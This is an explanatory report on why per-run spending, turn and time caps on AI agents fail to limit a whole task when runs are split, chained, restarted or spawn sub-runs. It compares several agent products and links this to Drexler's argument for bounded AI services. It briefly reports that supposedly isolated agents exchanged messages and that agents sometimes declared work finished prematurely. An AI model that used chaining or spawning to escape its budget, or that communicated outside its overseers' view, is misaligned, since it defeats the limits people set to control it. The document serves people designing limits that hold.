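# How splitting, chaining and restarting AI tasks defeats per-run budgets, and how to make a limit hold

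## Why a limit on each run does not limit the task

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a job with tools. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. A run is one execution of an agent, from launch until it finishes, crashes or someone stops it. Nobody can predict exactly how many steps a job will need, and an agent that has lost its way may keep calling tools without making progress. People who deploy agents therefore often set a per-run cap, which is a hard limit on the money, text, time or actions each run may use.

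A per-run cap works, within a margin, on the run it applies to. But people usually want to limit the task, meaning the piece of work they asked for, and a task can take any number of runs. Suppose a small company has a coding agent move its billing software to a new version of a payments library, with a cap of $5 a run. Each time a person or a program launches the agent on that job, the company can spend another $5, though it may believe it agreed to spend only $5 in total.

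### Runs, caps and counters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes what happens inside a run in its guide to the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The software sends the model a prompt, the available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Each of these cycles is a turn, and they repeat until the model responds without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example of a small repair, the agent runs a test suite and finds three failures, reads the two relevant files on the next turn, then edits the code and tests it again, and finally reports that everything passes. A cap of two turns would have ended that run before the edit. Developers can also set a limit in dollars. If they set neither limit, the run continues until the model stops requesting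 tools.

Caps on different quantities catch different faults. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that hosts agents, budgets model calls, tool calls, tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for), bytes read and written, processor time, elapsed time and memory. Some frameworks use only the simplest cap, a limit on the number of calls. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, reports that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limit how many calls an agent makes but not the price of each call. Gleap, which makes customer-support software, uses two limits together. Its dollar cap starts at $1 a run, and a fixed limit on steps catches agents that loop so cheaply that the dollar cap would take a long time to stop them. At three-quarters of the dollar cap, the agent receives a notice to wrap up, and many runs then end properly. At the cap,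 the software stops the run and marks it as over budget.

A dollar counter lags behind the spending. The provider reports how many tokens a response used only when it delivers the response, so Anthropic's software compares spending with the cap afterwards. The response that crosses the cap still completes and is still charged for, and the excess is called overshoot. Software can check before the call instead, but then it has to estimate the cost. In one experiment in *Token Budgets*, a version with a crude estimate spent $0.0090 on average against a cap of $0.0054. A version that measured the full length of each request in bytes never went over the cap, because it refused the calls that would have exceeded it.

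Whether a limit carries over from one run to the next depends partly on where the counter is kept. In the Agent SDK, software on the customer's side keeps it. That software estimates spending by multiplying token counts by a built-in price list, and Anthropic warns that the estimate can drift from the real bill. Unless someone has arranged to save it, a counter kept in the run's own software is lost when the run ends, and the next run starts from zero. Anthropic also lets developers attach a cap to a session, a stored conversation that several runs can resume.

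### Bounded tasks as a safety property

A $5 cap limits a bill, but the same idea has an older and more ambitious use in keeping very capable AI systems safe. At EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in 2018, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, said that AI systems perform services "in bounded time with bounded resources". His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) builds a long argument on that observation.

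Drexler was answering a worry called instrumental convergence: a system with almost any far-reaching goal has reason to gather resources, protect itself and grow more capable, because all of these help with the goal. He recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that the worry applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and more intelligence does not change that. For a task that ends, collecting resources for the long term is waste, and developers can train a system to avoid waste by penalising its resource use. In a later essay on "open agencies", arrangements in which separate AI systems propose, criticise and carry out plans, Drexler contrasts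 the power-seeking of an open-ended agent with bounded tasks that "include time and budget constraints".

Drexler's argument is a good one, but it doesn't carry over easily to the $5 cap, because his bound is on the task and the cap is only on the run. A translation task is finished when the sentence is in French, so there is no reason to continue. A run can reach its cap in the middle of the work, leaving the company with a billing system half on the old library and half on the new. Somebody still wants the other half done, and the cap has stopped only the current run from doing it.

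Work can continue without limit even when every piece of it is bounded. Drexler himself describes such a case. The pursuit of better technology across the world economy, he writes, consists of loosely coupled research tasks, each with a limited scope and duration, while the pursuit as a whole has no end. He calls such system-wide tendencies "tropisms" and denies that they amount to an agent with a will. He may well be right, but the work uses the same total resources either way.

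Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised the same issue in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepted that many individual services could be naturally bounded, but doubted that this was true of the overseer, the system that decides which services to call and combines their results. He thought the overseer would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by building the overseer from bounded services too, and that they would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified system. That dispute remains open. Whether the overseer's total budget is bounded is easier to settle, because one can check whether the software limits how many runs it may launch.

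Limits on the parts of a task also limit the whole if they meet a condition that *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets for agents that delegate work. If a parent has budget B, the budgets b₁, b₂ and so on that it gives its children must sum to no more than B. In a trial with three agents researching 50 topics, no allocation broke this rule. But an agent can still spend more than its allocation. One with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes the general weakness that a monitor that checks between actions cannot stop a single call from exceeding the budget. A plain per-run cap does not limit even the total allocated, because each new run gets its own B instead of drawing on a shared budget.

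### Splitting, chaining and restarting

Splitting a task among several runs, each with its own cap, is often sensible engineering. When a run hits its step limit, Gleap advises its customers to narrow the job or split it across two agents, since a task too broad for one agent is a common cause. Splitting the job also doubles the money available, because the limit applies to each run separately. If the billing company uses one run to convert invoices, another to convert refunds and a third to repair the tests, it has authorised $15 in total.

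In chaining, a new run receives the last run's results and continues its unfinished work. The coding agent reaches its $5 limit with 40 of 90 files converted. A new run then opens the same folder, reads the notes there and starts at file 41.

Restarting means beginning the same task again with the counter at zero, with or without earlier results. For example, an agent might spend its $5 without making progress because it misread an error message. The developer then discards the changes and launches it again.

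The agent, the orchestrator or the operator can split, chain or restart a task. The agent can do so if it has a tool that launches other runs. The orchestrator, the software that launches, retries, schedules and connects runs, can do so when, for instance, a rule written for network failures treats an exhausted budget as another error to retry. The operator, the person who starts the agent or decides whether it continues, can do so with one click. None of them needs to intend harm, or even to know that a budget has started over.

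### The arithmetic

Let B be the cap and o the largest overshoot a run can incur. A run stops once its spending reaches B, so before its final response it had spent less than B, and that response adds at most o. If helper agents are still working at that moment, o has to include whatever they spend before they stop. One run therefore costs at most B + o, and for N runs

total spend ≤ N(B + o).

With a cap of $5 and an overshoot of up to 40 cents, one run costs at most $5.40 and ten runs cost at most $54. Runs that finish early cost less, but the total has a ceiling only if something limits N, and neither B nor o does. Two hundred runs that each use their full $5 reach $1,000, and two thousand reach $10,000. Gleap tells its customers that an agent triggered a thousand times can spend a thousand times the cap, so the cap protects against one bad run and the volume depends on how often the trigger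 fires.

Lowering the cap is a poor fix on its own. If the work continues in new runs, a smaller cap splits it into more runs, and each one can overshoot its cap. Ten runs at $5 and fifty runs at $1 both have nominal budgets of $50, but if each run can overshoot by 40 cents, the worst case is $54 for the ten and $70 for the fifty.

The count rises faster when runs can launch runs. Suppose each may launch k others with fresh caps, and those may do the same, down to depth d. The original run is one budget, its children are k budgets, their children are k², and so on, which gives

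1 + k + k² + … + k^d

budgets in all. For k greater than 1 this equals (k^(d+1) − 1)/(k − 1). When k is 1 the tree has no branches, each run has a single successor, and the sum is d + 1; that is the count for a chain. If the coding agent may launch three helpers and each helper three more, k is 3 and d is 2, so there are 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 budgets and the company has authorised $65. Restarting the whole tree three times makes four executions of it, or $260.

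| Arrangement at $5 a run | Budgets | Total before overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | $5 |
| Three helpers (k = 3, d = 1) | 4 | $20 |
| Helpers launch three more each (d = 2) | 13 | $65 |
| One level deeper (d = 3) | 40 | $200 |
| The 13-run tree, restarted three times | 52 | $260 |

Overshoot of 40 cents a run would raise the last figure to $280.80. The totals in the table can occur even when every run's logged spending is within its cap or a few cents over. The formula applies only when each run gets a fresh cap. Anthropic counts spending by the Agent SDK's own subagents toward the budget of the run that launched them, so a tree of those subagents shares a single $5 budget. Getting 13 budgets requires launching the helpers as separate runs.

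The same arithmetic applies to tokens and actions. *Agent Contracts* limited its research agent to six web searches, so thirteen runs with that limit could make 78. Elapsed time can show less of the extra work than the bill does, because runs can overlap. Thirteen runs limited to one hour each allow thirteen hours of work, but they can all finish within three hours if the runs in each generation happen at the same time and each generation starts when the previous one ends.

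### What chaining needs

Chaining defeats a cap when the new run has a fresh counter and also receives carried state, meaning files, notes, checkpoints or summaries that outlast the old run. Suppose the library migration needs $12 of work and each run is capped at $5. If the old count carried over, the second run would start at $5 and have nothing left to spend. If the count reset but the files were lost, the second run would spend its $5 getting roughly as far as the first did. With both a fresh counter and the files, three runs finish the job, or somewhat more if each new run spends much of its money reading what the previous one left.

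A cap on each run might be meant to limit total spending or to limit what the agent can achieve. An agent that restarts from nothing can spend without limit, but it will never complete a $12 job under a $5 cap unless a later attempt finds a way to do it for $5 or less, so the cap still limits what it can achieve. Under chaining, where each run continues the previous run's work, the cap limits neither. Anyone who relies on caps to keep an AI system from pursuing large projects, for reasons like Drexler's, has more reason to worry about chaining than about restarting.

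Splitting can also finish a job larger than the cap, but only if the job can be divided into separate parts. Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide easily, and gave his own essay as an example, since he had to keep in mind a changing overall impression of Drexler's ideas while he wrote. Chaining does not require separate parts, because each run can continue the whole job from where the last one stopped.

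Anthropic documents both conditions for the Agent SDK. A resumed session restores its earlier context, but its earlier spending does not count against the new call's dollar cap. Changing how spending is counted is easier than preventing work from carrying over, because the company has already paid for the 40 converted files and would have to pay for them again if the next run could not use them.

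## When current agent software sets the counter back to zero

Any product that caps an agent's spending must apply the cap to some unit of work, and the count restarts whenever a new unit begins. The Agent SDK applies its cap to a run, which is one call to the function that starts the agent. Three other products apply their caps to a session: Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic's platform hosts the session and does the counting; Docker Agent, a tool from the container software company Docker for building and running agents; and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also available as a command-line program and an SDK.

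A per-session cap covers more of a task than a per-call cap, but anyone who starts another session gets a new budget.

### Calls, sessions and deployments

Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* confirms that the Agent SDK's dollar cap doesn't count a session's earlier spending. A developer who leaves the cap at $5 and resumes the billing agent's session twice can therefore spend about $15 in total.

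A program can also keep one call open and send the agent further messages through it. Anthropic then adds the cost of each message to the same total, and once the total reaches the cap, later messages in the conversation end with a budget error. However, the `/clear` command, which empties the conversation, also resets the budget. People may use it just to save money, since each step costs more in a long conversation, but it also gives the agent a new $5 and leaves its earlier file edits in place.

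Unlike the Agent SDK, Claude Managed Agents keeps counting when a paused session continues. Anthropic's *Session budgets* says that the developer sets the budget when creating the session. In *Budgets*, a worked example for developers, Avilla (2026) set a cap of 10 cents and had an agent write a market report. The session paused at 12 cents. Avilla tried to lower the cap to one cent, but the platform rejected the change because a new cap has to exceed what the session has already spent. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, which left $4.88 to spend, and the agent finished the report at a total of $1.83, including the first 12 cents. In the Agent SDK, a resumed call with a $5 cap would have had the whole $5 to spend.

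A new Managed Agents session starts at zero, though, and the service can start new sessions automatically. A deployment is a saved setup that launches an agent on a schedule. Developers can give a deployment a budget, but the platform applies the cap separately to each session the deployment starts. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* notes that a $20 cap allows about $20 on every run. Its example is a compliance scan every Friday evening, so a $20 cap would allow about $1,040 over 52 weeks. A developer can also start a run by hand, even while the schedule is paused, and that session gets its own copy of the cap. Lowering the deployment's budget affects only sessions that start afterwards.

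Docker Agent keeps counting for as long as a session lasts. Docker's *Budget* explains that a limit that restarted with every message would not be a ceiling. Docker gives a similar reason for making agents share a budget: with separate allowances, "the ceiling would mean nothing for exactly the workloads that most need one". This reasoning is sound, but it also applies to sessions, and each new session starts a fresh budget, as Docker acknowledges. A script that opened one session for each of the billing company's 90 files would get 90 budgets.

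Copilot is the hardest of the four to classify. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* describes a limit on how many AI credits, priced at one cent each, a session may spend. The command-line program has a separate option that limits a single unattended run. In the SDK, a program sets the limit when it creates a session and can set it again when it resumes one. The software stores the session's total usage for resuming, so old spending could count against the limit after a resume. But GitHub defines the limit as covering the session's "current accounting window", and the command-line program offers to reset the limit once a session has used it up, which suggests that one session can contain several windows. If an agent has used its 30 credits and a developer resumes the session with a limit of 30, the agent might get nothing or another 30 credits. A developer who depends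 on either outcome should test it.

| Limit | What it counts | Do sub-agents count? | What starts the count again | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent SDK, dollar cap | Estimated cost of one call | Yes | A new call, even one that resumes a session; `/clear` | After each model response |
| Managed Agents, session budget | Model tokens, web searches and running time at list prices | Yes, in one shared budget | A new session | Before each model request |
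| Managed Agents, deployment budget | The same, separately for each session | Yes, within each session | Every scheduled or manual run | Before each model request |
| Docker Agent | Dollars, tokens or working time | Yes | A new session | Between turns |
| Copilot, session limit | AI credits, including background work | Yes | A new session; possibly a reset or a resume | After each model call |

### What the counter includes

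All four products count the spending of sub-agents, so an agent normally cannot get more money by using the built-in delegation within a session. In Docker Agent this depends on the configuration, because a developer can define several named budgets, each shared only by the agents that use it. If the developer also sets a run-wide budget, it limits the combined spending of all the agents.

In the Agent SDK, the dollar cap matters more than the other limits on sub-agents. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* says that, by default, sub-agents can nest three layers deep and twenty can work at once. Neither default limits how many the agent launches in total, because it can start another whenever one finishes. The dollar cap does limit the total, provided the developer sets one and the SDK runs version 2.1.217 or later of Claude Code, the program inside it. Starting with that version, Claude Code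 refuses new sub-agents at the cap and stops those still running in the background.

When a conversation nears the maximum length a model can handle, the software has the model summarise the older parts. This step, called compaction, adds to spending without visible progress on the task, and a long job may need it many times. GitHub counts compaction toward the session limit, and Docker counts it toward the run-wide budget. Otherwise, this spending could escape the limit. Compaction also shortens the conversation, so a developer who watches only its length would see it fall while spending continued to rise.

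Managed Agents counts more than the model's work toward a session's budget. Anthropic adds web searches at $10 per 1,000 and the session's running time at 8 cents an hour, so 500 searches alone use up a $5 budget. The budget does not limit charges from outside companies. If the coding agent rents a test server from another provider, the provider bills for that separately.

A dollar counter also needs a price for every model. Docker Agent adds nothing to the dollar total for a model it has no price for, such as one a company hosts itself. It displays a warning, but the total stays at zero however much the agent uses the model, so the dollar cap never stops the run. The developer can enter a price by hand or add a limit on tokens. Managed Agents will not create a budgeted session if any of its models lacks a list price. Anthropic's choice is less convenient but better for anyone who wants the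 limit to hold, because nobody is there to read a warning when an agent runs unattended.

Products can also measure the same hour of work differently. If five agents in one session work at the same time for an hour, Managed Agents counts one hour of running time, because it counts overlapping activity once. Docker Agent defines working time as the sum of the agents' turns, so by that definition the same work would use five hours of the limit. Docker excludes idle time so that a session does not run out of time while its user is reading or away.

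### Reported totals and enforced caps

The cost that software reports at the end of a run may not be the amount it compares with the cap. In the Agent SDK the two figures now follow opposite rules. When a call resumes a session, Claude Code restores the session's earlier spending and includes it in the reported total, but it leaves that spending out of the count against the cap. Before version 2.1.277, the reported total also began at zero. Three calls in one session that each spend $5 would produce these figures:

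| Call | Counted against the $5 cap | Reported before 2.1.277 | Reported since 2.1.277 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original call | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Session resumed once | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Session resumed twice | $5 | $5 | $15 |

The $5 cap worked as designed three times, but a developer who sees a $15 total beside it might think it failed. The older reports were worse for tracking the budget, because no single report showed that the session had cost more than $5.

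Developers on older versions had to add a session's reports together to get its total cost. In the new version, each report includes the earlier ones, so the latest report is the total. Adding the reports from three $5 calls now gives $5 + $10 + $15 = $30, although the session cost $15. For N calls that each cost c, the mistaken sum is cN(N + 1)/2, so the reports from ten $5 calls add up to $275 instead of $50. On an older version, a script that reads only the latest report undercounts and returns $5 for the three-call session instead of $15.

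Forks cause a similar error. A fork copies a session so that the agent can try a different approach, and the copy inherits the reported total. If a session has cost $5 and two forks each spend $3 more, each fork reports $8. The reports add up to $16, but the real cost is $11.

Clearing a conversation resets both the reported total and the count against the cap. Suppose a call has a $5 cap. The agent spends $4, the program sends `/clear`, and the agent spends another $3. The call has cost $7, but the last report shows $3 and the cap never takes effect. Anthropic tells developers to calculate the true total by adding the last report before each `/clear` to the final one. The commands `/reset` and `/new` also reset the reported totals.

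After a crash, the final report may show zero tokens and zero dollars. If the program received an earlier report during the same call, it can use that one. Otherwise it can add up the input and cached tokens listed with the main agent's messages, but it cannot recover the output tokens, the sub-agents' usage or the dollar cost. Claude Code saves a session's totals when the process exits normally, so the session's later reports may also omit what the crashed call spent. If the billing agent crashes after spending $4.80 and a new run then spends its full $5, the company's own records could show $5 for work that cost $9.80.

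Managed Agents enforces the limit using the exact cost but reports the cost in whole cents, so the two figures can differ by up to half a cent. It also reports a cost for each thread, which is one agent's conversation within the session. The thread costs do not add up exactly to the session's total, because the platform rounds each one separately and leaves out running time. A budget based on them will therefore be slightly off.

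The session budget also uses public list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before spending that much. The Agent SDK's estimate is not guaranteed to err on the safe side in this way, and Anthropic tells developers not to bill customers or trigger financial decisions from it. The SDK's own dollar cap still uses that estimate to decide when to stop the agent.

### Limits on turns

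In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the turn count can reset to zero while the dollar count continues. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the turn limit counts only turns in which the model uses a tool. If the agent reaches the limit while another message is waiting, the software starts on that message with a new turn count. With a limit of 30, an agent with four more messages in the queue could take 150 turns, unless it reaches the dollar cap first.

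Sub-agents can have their own turn limits. When a sub-agent reaches its limit, Claude Code returns the unfinished work labelled as partial, and developers can resume the sub-agent with its full conversation. For a whole run that has used up its turns, a comment in Anthropic's sample code advises resuming with a higher limit, but it is unclear from the comment whether the old turns still count. If they did, a higher limit would be necessary because the same limit would leave no turns, but a developer might also raise the limit after the count started over, simply to allow more turns.

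Whether the count restarts when a task is resumed matters just as much for frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which rely on limits of this kind. If it does restart, the limit applies to each run separately, like the Agent SDK's dollar cap.

A developer can run a quick test on any framework by giving an agent a job that takes about ten tool calls and a limit of three. After the run stops, the developer resumes it with the same limit. If the agent makes three more calls, the limit applies to each run separately. If it stops at once, the count has carried over. The same test works for a dollar or credit limit. It is worth repeating after an upgrade, because one release changed what the Agent SDK reports for a resumed session.

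### Overshoot in a thousand small runs

The other products can overshoot their caps just as the Agent SDK does. Managed Agents checks before each request and Copilot checks after each one returns, but both let a request finish once it has begun. Docker Agent lets a whole turn finish, including any tools in use. If an agent starts a 40-minute test suite just before it reaches a 10-minute limit, Docker Agent stops the run only after the tests finish.

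In one recorded case, Avilla's session spent $0.12 against a cap of $0.10. If 1,000 runs each went over by the same two cents, they would cost $120 against a nominal budget of $100. The platform rounds to the nearest cent, so the session's exact cost at that point was between 11.5 and 12.5 cents, and the 1,000 runs would cost between $115 and $125. Anthropic and Docker also give examples of overshoot in their documentation, but as illustrations, not measurements.

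| Case | Cap | Spent | Over the cap | Cost of 1,000 such runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avilla's session | $0.10 | $0.12 | 20% | $120, not $100 |
| Anthropic's example | $0.50 | $0.53 | 6% | $530, not $500 |
| Docker's example | $0.0300 | $0.0312 | 4% | $31.20, not $30 |

These totals are for the case where every run reaches its cap and overshoots it by the same amount. Many runs will finish early and cost less. But a company that launches thousands of small runs may never notice the overspend, because each log shows only a cent or two of it.

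Two cents would be only 0.4 per cent of a $5 cap. But a run that has spent nearly $5 usually has a much longer conversation, which the model has to process again for the response that crosses the cap. The excess is therefore likely to be larger in dollars than in Avilla's short session, even if it is a smaller share of the cap.

Agents working in parallel increase the overshoot further. Anthropic puts the maximum overshoot on Managed Agents at one model request per thread, so ten threads can have ten requests under way when their shared total reaches the cap. By default, the Agent SDK lets a main agent and twenty sub-agents work at once. If each had a 20-cent response under way when the total reached the cap, the overshoot could reach $4.20, and a run with a $5 cap could end at about $9.20.

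Developers can allow for overshoot by setting the cap below the amount they are willing to spend. To keep 1,000 runs within $100 when each may go over by two cents, they would set the cap at 8 cents per run. Judging by Avilla's log, this probably would not have worked for the market report. Avilla says the budget counts the cost of tokens, but the log lists only 471 input tokens and 606 output tokens, and perhaps some cached text. It also lists ten web searches, which alone cost 10 cents at Anthropic's current price.

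If the platform was already charging for searches, a single response and the ten searches it started probably used the entire budget before the platform's next check. A cap of 8 cents, or even one cent, would then have produced the same 12-cent bill, and a thousand such runs would have cost $120. A cap checked between steps cannot keep a run's cost below that of its first step. To spend less, the developer would have to limit the step itself, for example by allowing only three searches at a time.

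## How unfinished work passes from one run to the next

A language model has no memory of earlier runs. The billing company's second run can start at file 41 only because the first run's files and notes are still on disk. Developers have spent years improving this saved state, mostly for reasons unrelated to spending caps.

### What a run leaves behind

Developers spread a large project over many sessions mainly because it doesn't fit into one context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. They do this even when they have plenty of money. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and context.

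In Anthropic's harness, the first session only sets up the project. The agent writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of features to build, and makes the first entry in Git, which records the history of the project's files. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and Git history to learn the state of the project, makes a little progress, and leaves tidy code and an updated log for the next session.

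Anthropic designed these records to prevent two failures. Agents tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of context, leaving a half-built feature and no explanation. The next agent then had to guess what had happened and spent a long time getting the basic site working again. Later in a project, an agent would sometimes see that many features worked and declare the job finished. In both cases the agent had the existing code but no record of the plan. With the feature list, a later agent can at least check which features still fail.

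A per-run cap can cause the same problem, because it may stop a run halfway through an edit. Gleap's warning at three-quarters of the cap helps by giving the agent time to record its progress.

Carried state can be stored outside the project folder. Claude Code once relied on a single file of standing instructions, but Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes memory, artifacts and skills that also carry context from one session to another. A developer who wants a fresh start has to check those places too. State can also pass between runs that their operator believes are separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident.

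A harness can also take full control of what passes between runs. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, built a system for automated research in which no agent keeps its conversation. The harness stores the candidate solutions and their measured results. For each new session it assembles only what that agent needs, such as its assignment, its best code so far and the outcome of its last trial. When the task was to make a small program run in fewer processor cycles, this system matched the best final result of three competing systems with 93 per cent fewer tokens. The researchers ran each system three times on that task, but most of their other comparisons rest on a single run. Even so, a chain of fresh runs can clearly be a good alternative to one long run.

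### Two thousand sessions on one compiler

The best-documented long chain is an experiment that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran in early 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They worked for two weeks through nearly 2,000 sessions, at a total cost of just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processors.

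Sessions averaged about $10 each, with roughly a million input tokens, 70,000 output tokens and 50 lines of finished code. A $10 cap per session would have cut off the more expensive ones but not limited the project's total spending, because a simple loop started a new session whenever one ended. The loop had no end condition, although one loop stopped when an agent accidentally killed the process running it.

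Each session began in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a working environment. The agent fetched the shared code from Git and claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected one claim, and the agent that made it had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code and deleted the text file. Carlini also instructed agents to keep extensive progress files, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

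These records were enough as long as the agents could work on separate problems. Compiling Linux was a single large problem, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini made the job divisible by changing the test. He used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler to compile the rest. The files were selected at random each time, so the agents could find and fix different bugs.

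By the end, new features and fixes often broke parts that already worked, and Carlini judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Neither session length nor cost had set that limit.

Newer models can work with fewer handoffs. In a 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit. Summarising the conversation did not fix this, so the developers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handoff file, which used more tokens and added delay and complexity. With Opus 4.5 they could drop these resets and run the agents in one continuous session. A later version of the harness, using Opus 4.6, built a music production program in about four hours for $124. A $5 cap per run would have split that work into at least 25 runs, creating handoffs that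 the model no longer needed.

### What the next run has to work out again

A new run that inherits files still has to understand them. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this effort by interrupting a coding agent partway through 75 software repairs. They saved the files at 181 points and gave each set to a new agent in four ways: alone, with the full log of the first agent's actions, with a free-form summary, and with structured notes. The table gives their results when both agents used the same Qwen model. An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

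| What the new agent received | Median events | Prompt tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

The full log reduced events the most, but the summary saved more tokens because it was much shorter. When two other models took over, the log or notes reduced events by 20 to 58 per cent and prompt tokens by 42 to 59 per cent.

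Files show what an agent changed, but often not why it made the change, what it tested or which attempts failed. So agents given only the files needed the most events when the first agent had seen a test fail and edited the code in response. The billing agent might spend two dollars discovering that a promising fix breaks refunds, then undo the fix. The files would contain no trace of the attempt, and the next run could spend another two dollars repeating it.

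Notes had a smaller and less reliable effect on whether the new agent succeeded, and for two of the three models the gains were not statistically significant. The success rates in the table somewhat overstate how well agents finish incomplete work, because at 61 of the 181 points the code was already correct and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where work remained, agents with only the files solved between 13.6 and 23.6 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, while agents with the most helpful form of handoff solved between 23.6 and 28.2 per cent. All three models were fairly small, and stronger ones may recover more from files alone.

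A summary can also leave out something important. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software jobs, one harness summarised the context in 71 scored trials, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9 per cent of the trials without a summary. This is weak evidence against summaries, because a harness tends to use them in the longest trials, many of which may already have been going badly.

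### Saving work when a run has to stop

A checkpoint is a saved state from which work can resume. *MemMux* (Muku, 2026) describes software that saves a checkpoint of an agent's unfinished work just before killing the agent for exceeding its budget. The budget is for computer memory, which several coding agents on one machine can easily exhaust. MemMux first tries milder measures, such as putting an idle agent to sleep, and kills an agent only if it has to.

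In a trial that Muku ran once, on a Mac, an agent made an edit without committing it to Git and then used 2,109 mebibytes of memory, exceeding its budget of 1,600. MemMux recorded the current Git version, a list of the changed files and a digital fingerprint of the changes. It then ended all the agent's processes and left the folder and the edit intact. MemMux can't yet resume an agent it has killed this way, so someone would have to relaunch the work from the folder.

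A relaunched agent can use the memory freed when the previous one stopped, so relaunching need not take the machine over its memory budget. Money already spent can't be reused this way, so relaunching the billing agent with a new $5 adds to the task's cost. Saving the work is still sensible, because otherwise the company might have paid the first $5 for nothing.

The time a checkpoint saves is hard to predict, and can be less than the preserved work originally took. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) interrupted a coding agent on 12 software repairs and compared recovery from a checkpoint with recovery from an earlier state. On the ten tasks where the recoveries passed the final tests, resuming from a first checkpoint took 100.8 seconds on average, while starting afresh took 200.8. The checkpoint preserved work that had originally taken 156.5 seconds, so resuming from it saved only 64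 per cent of that time.

A second checkpoint, one step later, preserved another 41.8 seconds of work but didn't shorten recovery, which took 100.6 seconds from the later checkpoint and 99.5 from the earlier one. Akewar and Ranjan call recovery "a re-derivation rather than a replay", meaning that the agent works out afresh what to do instead of repeating its old steps. The similar times suggest that much of the recovery went into getting oriented and checking the result, though the figures don't separate these from the remaining work. The tasks were short, with three or four steps each and almost three-quarters of the work in the first step, so later checkpoints could help more in a long project.

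### The price of a chain

Suppose a job would cost W in one uninterrupted run, and each run in a chain spends h catching up before it does anything new. With a cap of B, each run has B − h left for new work. The chain therefore needs

N = W / (B − h)

runs, rounded up to a whole number, and costs W + Nh in total. If the billing migration turns out to need $60 of work, with $1 of catching up per run and a $5 cap, each run does $4 of new work. The company pays for 15 runs and $75, of which $15 goes on catching up. (Strictly, the first run has nothing to catch up on, which brings the total down to $74.)

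A lower cap makes the same job more expensive:

| Cap per run | New work per run | Runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $19 | 4 | $64 |
| $10 | $9 | 7 | $67 |
| $5 | $4 | 15 | $75 |
| $3 | $2 | 30 | $90 |
| $2 | $1 | 60 | $120 |
| $1.25 | $0.25 | 240 | $300 |
| $1 | nothing | no end | no limit |

The table leaves out overshoot. A manager who cuts the cap from $5 to $2 to reduce spending would raise the cost of finishing the migration by $45.

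In this model, progress stops only when B is no more than h, but spending can continue even then. A loop that launches 2,000 runs at $1 each would spend $2,000 reading the same files without converting any more.

h changes as the work goes on. Carlini observed that agents spend significant time orienting themselves, especially on large projects, so h may rise as the code grows. If it reached $5 halfway through the migration, the chain would stall. Good notes lower h. If they reduced it from $1 to 50 cents, the $60 job would take 14 runs and cost $67, and the chain could continue under any cap above 50 cents.

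The formula also assumes that a run can save its work at any point, but some steps are useful only when complete. If one database conversion costs $4.50 and each run has $4 left after catching up, the chain never gets past that step, even though B is well above h.

### Restarting without earlier results

If the developer deletes everything after a failed run, the next run is another attempt at the whole job. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, regardless of how the earlier ones went. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success within n runs is

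1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1, the chance is 10 per cent for one run, 52 per cent for seven, 65 per cent for ten and 90 per cent for 22. At $5 each, those 22 runs could cost $110.

The expected cost is lower, because the developer stops after the first success. The first run always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. These probabilities add up to an expected 1/p runs, so the expected spend is at most B/p, ignoring overshoot. For p = 0.1, that is ten runs and $50 on average. However, there is about a 12 per cent chance that the first 20 runs all fail, after as much as $100 of spending.

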